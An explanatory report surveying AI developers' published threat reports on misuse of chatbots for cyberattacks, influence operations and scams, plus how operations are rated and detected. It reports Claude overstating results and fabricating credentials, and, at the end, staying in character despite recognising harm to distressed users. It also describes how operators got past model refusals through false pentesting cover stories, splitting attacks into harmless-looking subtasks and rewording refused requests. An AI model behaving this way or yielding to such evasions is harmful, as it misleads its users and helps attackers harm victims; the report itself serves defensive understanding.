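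The Breakout Scale rates the whole operation, whoever or whatever wrote the material, so the rating doesn't mean that ChatGPT helped the operation spread that far. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content with it. An operation could reach Category 5 with almost no help from AI, or stay in Category 1 even if ChatGPT wrote all its text.

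Some ratings depend on a generous reading of the categories. OpenAI put an Iranian campaign in Category 4 after it placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized online outlets. One of these outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), so the articles may well have found readers. But Nimmo's 2020 paper defines traditional media as newspapers, broadcasters and others that don't mainly publish online. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff don't review such posts before publication. Under Nimmo's definition, the community section is closer to social media than to a newspaper.

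OpenAI separately rated the same campaign's social media comments Category 2 because they drew little engagement. Readers learn more from separate ratings than from a single rating for the whole campaign.

OpenAI has also corrected a rating after outside researchers found new evidence. In 2024 it put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently used technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2. OpenAI may have made other mistakes in cases that nobody outside the company has examined.

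NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found campaigns to place false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns using fake accounts. This is plausible, but if OpenAI's only evidence were the campaigns' Breakout categories, the finding would be true by definition, because the scale puts any operation that gets into the mainstream media directly in Category 4.

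### What the scale misses

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for operations that try to go viral but not for those that rely on personal relationships or on joining a community. For example, an operator who spends six months befriending one government adviser may not want an audience. The paper quotes a similar concern from Anthropic, which asked for new frameworks in April 2025 after finding a commercial service that ran fake personas for clients. It proposes a framework that would also consider people's individual conversations with AI and the information that models contain.

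OpenAI had this problem with an operation whose public posts it rated at the low end of Category 2. The operators had also tried to manipulate people in private, but OpenAI wrote that it had too little evidence to assess the impact of those attempts. Someone who saw only the rating might assume that the whole operation had failed.

OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* suggests also looking at institutional capacity. It describes a Chinese programme with hundreds of operators and thousands of accounts. The programme's posts criticising the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi got limited engagement, but an organisation that size can fail many times and try again. Capacity is harder to verify than a newspaper article, however, and this description came from material a user gave ChatGPT. Operators may exaggerate to impress their superiors, as OpenAI warned about the Russian group's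 reports.

### Readiness levels for weapons

When someone uses a chatbot to design a weapon, it is more useful to know how close the project is to a working weapon than to apply either scale. One scale concerns an operation's audience, and the other relies on MITRE's catalogue, which covers attacks on computers.

Engineers describe a technology's maturity with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed for space hardware and armed forces have since adopted. At level 1, someone has observed the basic principle. At level 3, experiments show that the idea can work. Level 6 requires a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and level 9 requires a finished system that has worked in actual use.

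Suppose a user asks a model for help with software that steers a drone towards a target. If the conversation contains only equations and a simulation, the project is probably around level 3. If the user uploads data from test flights over a field and asks why the drone turned too late, the project may have reached level 6. The second case is more urgent, even if both requests are for equally advanced code.

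The levels measure how mature a project is, not how destructive the weapon is. A crude device that drops a grenade from a hobby drone could be at level 9 while a long-range missile is still at level 3. The levels also don't measure uplift, which is how much the model helped. A project might go from level 3 to level 6 during a month of conversations with a model because the user hired an engineer that month. The AI developer also depends on what the user reveals, and a user who is fantasizing may describe test flights that never took place.

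### Suspected violence

OpenAI has published only an outline of the structured criteria it uses when a user may be planning violence. The clearest part is its threshold for telling the police, which is an imminent and credible threat to others.

OpenAI's test requires a threat to be both imminent and credible. In a sum like ARiES, a very high score for credibility could make up for a low one for imminence, but OpenAI's test doesn't allow this if reviewers apply the words literally. For example, a man who has bought a gun and chosen a date next spring may pose a credible threat, but not an imminent one. Someone who writes that he will kill his brother tonight has described something imminent, but he may not mean it.

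The stricter test makes sense because the result may be a police visit to someone's home, whereas a high ARiES score may only lead an investigator to take another look. But the outline doesn't show how reviewers decide that a threat is credible, so outsiders can't check whether two reviewers would judge the same conversation the same way.

### Other developers

Microsoft's cloud service rates the severity of individual prompts and answers, so its ratings don't measure how dangerous a customer is. Google's threat reports describe what actors did with Gemini, but Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published an equivalent of ARiES.

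This makes it hard to compare cases across companies. If a hacker uses Claude to write malware and Gemini to research victims, Anthropic might give the hacker a low score because it sees only a few unremarkable scripts, even if the hacker named the target hospital in requests to Gemini.

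## Cyberattack patterns in the published reports

The hackers in the first threat reports, from February 2024, used chatbots for ordinary tasks such as looking things up, fixing scripts and writing e-mails. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing AI agents that broke into companies and copied their data while people mostly chose the targets and reviewed the results. Google wrote in May 2026, though, that attackers still used AI models most often for research and troubleshooting.

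Most break-ins follow a similar course. The attackers look for a weakness, get in (often with a stolen password), collect more passwords, move to other computers and copy the data they want. In the early cases, attackers used the model to get advice on these steps or to write code for them, and carried out the steps themselves.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes several cases of people misusing Claude for cyberattacks. A Chinese actor used Claude as an adviser and programmer for nine months and appears to have compromised Vietnamese telecommunications providers and government databases. A seller in the UK used Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and offered it for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently couldn't have written the encryption code alone.

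### The extortion campaign of August 2025

In the main case of the August report, Claude took part in the break-ins themselves. A criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to log in from home, and the criminal targeted organisations with weak defences, apparently without particular victims in mind.

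The criminal gave Claude standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then helped collect passwords, disguised malicious programs as Microsoft software and sorted the stolen files by what they might be worth.

Claude also helped with the blackmail. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data instead of locking their files. Claude read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted those records. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

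Anthropic found GTG-2002 through ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators look for misuse without waiting for a routine alert. Its standard detection had apparently missed the campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity and gave technical indicators to its partners.

### GTG-1002

A month later, Anthropic detected a campaign in which people did even less of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them.

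The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless on its own. Many copies of Claude Code worked on these jobs in parallel, peaking at several requests per second, a pace no human operator could have kept up.

People stepped in at a few points. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

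Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but this share is a poor measure of how much that work mattered. The operators had built the system that coordinated the copies of Claude, and a ten-minute decision to attack a government agency matters more than several hours of scanning.

Claude also sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of 2025.

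Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention. Some security researchers criticised the report for offering too little technical evidence.

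### GTG-20006

The September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation whose operators automated its upkeep. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make military drones.

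The group used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to send phishing e-mails to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most unusually, AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rewrote any detected programs until the products no longer recognised them. Normally, once defenders learn to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker has to spend time replacing it. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, replace malware faster than defenders can respond.

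The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. When guests connected, the system sent them to the attackers' servers, where the attackers tried to trick them into installing malware. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Its report supports Anthropic's account of the technique, but Anthropic is the main source for what Claude contributed.

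The group took a drone maker's complete software kit for a vision system, more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and e-mail from at least eight organisations. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity but doesn't explain how it first noticed the group.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several loosely connected criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside by mistake. The operator also gathered stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Most of the operator's confirmed break-ins began with credentials from these two sources.

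One affiliate went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another broke into a software provider and used its systems to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Other victims included a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data and an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records.

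One of the attackers claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, a record of paid bounties is weaker evidence of good character than people running a verified access programme might hope.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with governments, industry partners and victims to limit the damage. As with the Russian group, it doesn't say what first led it to the accounts.

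### What OpenAI and Google found

OpenAI's cases look much tamer. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues described three groups whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

| Operators | What they used ChatGPT for | Link to known activity |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking | Components of programs that steal passwords and control computers remotely | They posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups |
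| Korean-speaking | Malware development and phishing e-mails, often about cryptocurrency | Overlap with attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea, reported by the security firm Trellix |
| Chinese-speaking | Phishing e-mails in several languages, and work on malware | Overlap with groups that Proofpoint and Volexity track |

ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so a Russian-speaking operator asked for pieces of code that were individually harmless and probably assembled them elsewhere. Nimmo and colleagues say much of this activity falls into a "gray zone", because an honest programmer might also ask how a browser stores passwords. They found no evidence that ChatGPT ran any of the operator's tools.

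OpenAI has published less about hacking since then. The contents page of its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, lists scams, influence operations and a case of "virtual targeting", but nothing labelled as a cyber operation. OpenAI may have found no cases worth publishing, or may simply have chosen to publish others.

Google can also see attacks from the victim's side, because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins. In November 2025, Google announced that attackers had moved from using AI for productivity to deploying malware that uses AI and can change its behaviour while it runs. Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, was more cautious in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, writing that attackers were "experimenting" with such malware.

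Google's May 2026 report describes a malicious Android program called PROMPTSPY, which sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and gets back instructions for where to tap. Other malware used AI more crudely. One program, from a family used against Ukrainian organisations, contained a lot of harmless code that a model had probably written to hide the program's purpose. This code included 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

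By the autumn, Google's findings resembled Anthropic's. CyberInsider's coverage of Google's September report says that one criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers the same report. In November, Google wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems with several agents. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) carried the headline "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but the post also promotes a Google security product.

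### New abilities or faster work?

Developers disagree about whether AI gives attackers new capabilities or only speeds up what they already do. Anthropic's reports sound much more alarming than the work of Nimmo and colleagues, who concluded in October 2025 that ChatGPT had given the attackers they studied no new capabilities. The Chinese-speaking group, for example, mainly gained better phishing e-mails and quicker fixes to its code.

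But the two companies' accounts are more similar than they seem. Anthropic also calls the attacks in its September 2026 report "familiar", because they relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. It says the change is in how much they cost.

Lower costs can put new victims at risk. Suppose a criminal believes there is a 5% chance that a small clinic would pay a $20,000 ransom, so an attack is worth $1,000 on average. If the attack takes 40 hours and the criminal values an hour at $50, it costs $2,000 and isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent reduces the criminal's own work to four hours, the attack costs $200 plus the cost of running the agent, which a criminal with a stolen AI key doesn't pay. The clinic is then worth attacking with the same method, as long as the agent costs less than $800 to run.

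Part of the disagreement is about whether "new" help means help that wasn't publicly available or help that lets an attacker do something they couldn't do before. OpenAI asks whether the attackers could have got the same help from public sources. By that test, the British ransomware seller gained nothing new, because anyone can read about encryption. But the seller could now sell working ransomware, and apparently couldn't have made it before.

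A zero-day exploit is stronger evidence of a new ability, because it attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Google reported one in May 2026 that got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The attackers still needed a valid password. The code had tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, so Google has high confidence that the attackers used an AI model, though probably not Gemini.

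Those clues show that a model probably wrote the code, but they are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google's other argument is that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting and traditional scanners tend to miss. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims, but their errors probably interfered with that plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The flaw now has a patch.

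Anthropic reports two cases of its own. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had agents search for flaws around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in a month. In its own lab, the group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

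Anthropic nevertheless says that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. That is defensible, because a previously unknown flaw can be of a well-known type, but the owner of a website hacked through such a flaw still had no patch to install.

The companies also studied different products at different times. The three groups OpenAI described used ChatGPT in 2025 to write code that they ran elsewhere, while many of the attackers Anthropic described used Claude Code, which can run commands itself. OpenAI's conclusion therefore doesn't contradict what Anthropic found a year later. Neither company could watch the same attackers work without AI, so both had to estimate how much difference AI made.

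The evidence is strongest that AI makes attacks faster and larger in scale. There is also fairly good evidence that it lets people with little skill do things they couldn't before. Only a few public cases involve AI helping attackers find unknown flaws, but Google and Anthropic both reported some in 2026.

Anthropic's cases also involve its weaker models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, but this is limited evidence that their safeguards work. The report covers cases up to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June and was then offline for weeks.

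### Warning signs

The reports mention several signs that an account may belong to an attacker:

- The user moves from preparation to live operations, for example from writing a scanning program to running it against a company's network.
- An agent carries out a long chain of steps with little human input, or repeats the same attack on one organisation after another. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days this way.
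- Someone other than the owner is using an access key. GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and blended its requests with the owners' normal traffic.
- The user rotates accounts. Google describes attackers who register accounts automatically and use up one free trial after another. The Korean-speaking operators in OpenAI's report seem to have used each account for a single narrow purpose.
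- The user keeps revising the same suspicious code across many conversations, which suggests continuing development and not a one-off experiment.
- The account shares an internet address or domain with a known group. Anthropic automatically banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had created before the group sent a single prompt, and it abandoned the other two.

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A penetration tester regularly moves from preparation to live work, and may well use agents that run overnight. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both claimed to be doing authorised tests, as an honest tester would. A combination of signs is more informative than any one alone. A tester with permission has little reason to rotate accounts and no reason to use a stranger's key.

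Stolen keys complicate enforcement because the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. If Anthropic bans the account, it may cut off a hospital or shop that is itself a victim. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the attackers took such keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

Theft of AI access is likely to grow, since underground prices for stolen access more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed.

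### Why sophistication no longer identifies the attacker

Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who was behind it, because AI can now do much of the work that used to require a large team. Investigators used to reason that intruders who had custom-built tools, exploited unknown flaws and handled dozens of victims at once probably had a large team, and that a large team often meant a government.

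In an invented example, ten state groups and 1,000 criminals are active. If all ten state groups but only two of the criminals can run a certain kind of campaign, and all who can are equally likely to run the next one, there is an 83% chance that a state is behind it. If AI enables 100 of the criminals to run it, the chance falls to 9%, even though the campaign looks the same to the victim.

Anthropic's report describes GTG-50029, a single activist who tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them. The activist also built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name, using tens of millions of stolen and leaked records. The report also describes GTG-10007, which targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of the people behind it were undergraduates at a Chinese university.

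A government may be behind an attack even when the tools are simple. Anthropic says that GTG-1002, which it attributes to a state, relied overwhelmingly on free security tools that anyone can download.

AI also weakens other clues to an attacker's identity. Programmers have coding habits that can identify them, but code written by a model tends to reflect the model's style. Grammatical mistakes in a phishing e-mail once could suggest the writer's native language, but a chatbot can now correct them.

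Investigators can still look at whom the attackers chose, what they did with the stolen data and what mistakes they made. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russia partly because the group used Russian and repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched the Android apps left a server address and several passwords exposed.

A group's choice of targets can be confusing. GTG-10007 used automated systems to scout foreign governments, as a spy agency might, but its members focused their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but doesn't name a government agency behind it.

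## Influence operations and scams in the published reports

A covert influence operation hides who is speaking, even when what it spreads is true. A government might invent a hundred citizens who all praise the same minister in one week. Scammers also invent people in large numbers, but they want money from each person they deceive.

Unlike hackers, who can see whether they have got into a network, propagandists often can't tell whether anyone believed them. The developers whose models they use usually know even less about whether the propaganda worked.

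### What operators ask for

The most obvious use of a model in an influence operation is to write posts. One person in Kenya had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, told it to make them look like spontaneous comments, and used the same method to advertise shops. Operators also ask models for software. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically.

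Running a large operation includes managing staff. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to help manage a local radio station that broadcast pro-Russian stories as if they were local journalism. According to Anthropic, Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also wrote the criteria that the operators used to score the journalists' articles, then recommended whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scoring, the user gave the weighting a neutral name and continued.

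Investigators can learn more from the progress reports that propagandists write for their superiors than from the propaganda itself. In a case that OpenAI published in February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

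The reports called the wider programme "cyber special operations". They described dozens of tactics, such as forging documents, filing abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts and impersonating US officials to intimidate critics. The staff also used Chinese models on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't observe this use. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these tactics, so the user probably hadn't made the programme up.

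### Think tanks and reporters that don't exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The institute's website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong name. The site presented an Australian professor of food chemistry as an expert on migration. It also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

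ChatGPT wrote none of those articles. The group used it mainly for social media posts that linked to the site, and those posts led OpenAI to the rest. One article called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so someone had probably used machine translation.

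In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a more ambitious Russian operation, which it named Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators hired real people in the region, who produced most of the centre's research and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI concluded the operators probably controlled the centre because they used ChatGPT to write about wages and dismissals.

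They also spread fakes. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In another clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. According to NPR, a Polish report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entry. That chain of events is well documented, but the operators also took credit for things they hadn't caused.

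OpenAI didn't attribute Dark Clark to a Russian agency, but the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations, far more than about any other Russian organisation. Anthropic linked the user in Bangui to Politology, so the same organisation may have used both companies' models on two continents.

The Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the war between the US and Iran to real editors. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. Antoniuk reports that the articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026. NBC News found at least 21 of the articles, under four of the names, in the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that has since removed the author pages. OpenAI thinks a commercial firm may have run the campaign for a client.

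People used false identities in two of OpenAI's February cases. In the first, a user who was probably in Russia wrote for African news sites as "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, where OpenAI could find no trace of him. In the second, people in several countries promoted Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They created Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. When the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone wrote about Rudnev, they left complaints under the magazine's posts about music.

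### Automated newsrooms

Other operators relied on volume. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites were aimed at readers on six continents. The agency used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real ones with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. It seems to have sold this service to whoever paid, though Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customers were.

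An operation in Malaysia combined fake news with fake supporters. Anthropic links it to a technology company in Istanbul, which used Claude Code to build a platform for manipulating elections and sold access to it. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. It managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before the operation used them. A dashboard let the user set the number of artificial views for each target, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The company also fabricated intelligence files about an opposition politician. Claude identified one of these as political defamation and refused to continue, so the user negotiated milder wording.

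In Bangladesh, one person ran a similar business with much less equipment. Each run of a program called "fake_news_3.py" had Claude write 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, so the program must have run about 100 times. The operator turned the results into videos for rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and wanted the videos to be simple enough for viewers who could barely read. Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved.

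Anthropic banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media outlets such as RT and Sputnik. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian articles. Several outlets then ran the same story so that it looked independently confirmed. Some of the material made defamatory claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 election. An employee of another state outlet used Claude to write captions and scripts for live television. In one case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings.

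### What gives operations away

On 11 September 2025, several of the French agency's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites looked independent, but they shared one hosting setup, and the agency had registered their domains within a ten-week period. This let Anthropic connect them all to one Claude account.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Hundreds of newspapers may publish the same agency report within minutes, and a regional newspaper group may host all its titles together. But newspapers normally name the news agency and the owner, and the reporters they name are real people.

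Many operators tell the model what they are doing. The staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, but named their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". People probably do this because a model gives better help when it knows the context, and because a chat feels private. Developers can't assume that all of these statements are true, since someone who claims to work for a ministry may be trying to impress a client.

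Some operators also try to hide that a model wrote their text. They either tell ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers associate with AI, or delete the dashes themselves afterwards. In one of the Godsin articles, the deletion left a garbled sentence, and OpenAI could match it to the original in its records.

Operators often use models from several companies, which makes the operators harder to track. The user behind Godsin asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Gemini and to edit an image that Gemini had apparently made. The Bangladeshi operator must have taken the image prompts to another company's model, because Claude couldn't produce images. Developers therefore depend on outside tips. OpenAI began investigating Godsin after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI.

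### Many articles, few readers

The table shows how much material Anthropic and OpenAI found from each operation and how far they could trace it.

| Operation | Scale | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| French agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages; more than 250 commenting accounts | Little engagement from real people |
| Malaysian platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities |
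| Bangladeshi pipeline | 29 Claude accounts; at least 300 false stories | Videos on three platforms; no wider audience found |
| Kenyan tweets | Batches of 50 | No real people, by Anthropic's assessment |
| Russian state media | Four Claude accounts; share of the outlets' output unknown | From about 2,000 views on Telegram to a television broadcast |
| Rudnev campaign | Six Facebook pages | Usually under ten reactions per post; some articles in regional news outlets |
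| "Manuel Godsin" | 53 articles | African news websites; about 3,000 followers on the largest Facebook page |
| International Burke Institute | Posts on five platforms | Few views per post; generally 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel |
| Iranian journalists | Almost 100 articles | About a dozen real outlets; few reactions |
| Dark Clark | A staffed think tank, forged documents and audio | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response |

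The number of articles an operation publishes is a poor guide to how many people it reaches. The French agency published about 170 times as many articles as Godsin, but Godsin's appeared on websites that already had readers. Johnson describes the October operations as the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI has reported, but OpenAI had already put the Godsin and Rudnev campaigns at the low end of Category 4 on the Breakout Scale because of the articles they placed. The Iranian journalists were in the same category.

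The quality of the text doesn't seem to make much difference to how many people see it. OpenAI studied a batch of comments that ChatGPT wrote for people linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network. Some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, apparently because more popular accounts posted some of them.

High share and view counts can also be fake. In Doppelganger, an older Russian campaign, typical posts on X had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, so OpenAI suspected that the operators had inflated the shares. OpenAI reported more believable figures for an Iranian operation in 2025, whose tweets got 150 to 350 views each but no likes, shares or comments. The Malaysian dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but that figure came from the people selling the views.

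Publication in a real outlet is better evidence of reach, although it doesn't show that anyone read the article. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state broadcasters carried the material, but those broadcasters would have had an audience without Claude, which mainly saved their staff time.

### Why developers seldom see the audience

An AI developer can watch an operator write a post, but once the operator copies it to Facebook, only Facebook can count how many people see it. The developer has to search the public internet for matching text, which works poorly if the operator edits or translates the text, reads it aloud in a video, or sends it in a private message. Anthropic couldn't find all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi videos, so the audience may have been larger than it knows.

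Early bans also make operations look weaker, because their low reach is partly the result of developers closing accounts before the operators have built an audience. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could attract real readers. But the near-identical articles appeared in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the network may have had at least three months to find readers and still failed.

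Developers can't always tell whether an influence operation reached its audience. In one case, which Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator used Claude to ghost-write testimony about the war in Sudan for two supposedly independent witnesses at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic describes testimony "delivered" in a live session in its summary, but says in its case study that it can't confirm the testimony reached its intended audience.

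Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates the Russian mercenaries, gave Anthropic the tip about the radio station in Bangui and helped identify the people involved. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which would have been much harder a few years ago. Linvill saw less benefit for the Russians, who mainly used AI as a shortcut and got caught because of it. This fits OpenAI's view that both operations closely resembled those from before AI. Linvill's assessment is an expert's judgement, not a measurement of what readers believed.

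Views, placements and denials can't measure belief. The Bolivian government's denial, for example, shows that officials took the water rumour seriously, but not how many people in La Paz believed it. The denial may also have introduced some people to the rumour.

### Scams

OpenAI divides a typical scam into three stages, in which the scammer makes contact (the "ping"), stirs up emotion (the "zing") and takes the money (the "sting"). One network, probably in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where workers used ChatGPT to write and translate increasingly romantic messages. A "mentor" then persuaded the men to complete paid tasks, such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. The workers called the last and largest payment "the kill", and used ChatGPT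 to prepare daily reports estimating its size for each victim.

Another network targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It created at least six fake law firms and a website that impersonated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It promised to recover the victims' losses but demanded fees first, including a 15% "service fee". The network used ChatGPT to produce a fake New York bar membership card and replies in the style of a lawyer. The FBI and at least one real law firm publicly warned about the scheme.

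OpenAI followed a lead from WhatsApp to another network around the Cambodian town of Poipet. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the network's members switched between romance, investment and gambling scams and fake police fines. Some of them also used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't establish each person's circumstances, but some of the people typing the messages may have been victims of forced labour, and a ban disrupts their work but doesn't free them.

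The losses are uncertain in all three cases because most of the evidence comes from the scammers. OpenAI first says the Indonesian dating scam was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. In its assessment of the impact, it says only that the scammers may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, and that it couldn't verify this.

Anthropic had better figures for a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, because Claude was generating the messages to victims. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 people who chatted with them. The personas sent about 2.4 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The apps advertised that everyone on them was human, and users paid to keep chatting.

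The studio mixed in about one real person for every three AI personas, to make video calls and calm suspicious users. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers, and a third model made profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few cases, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

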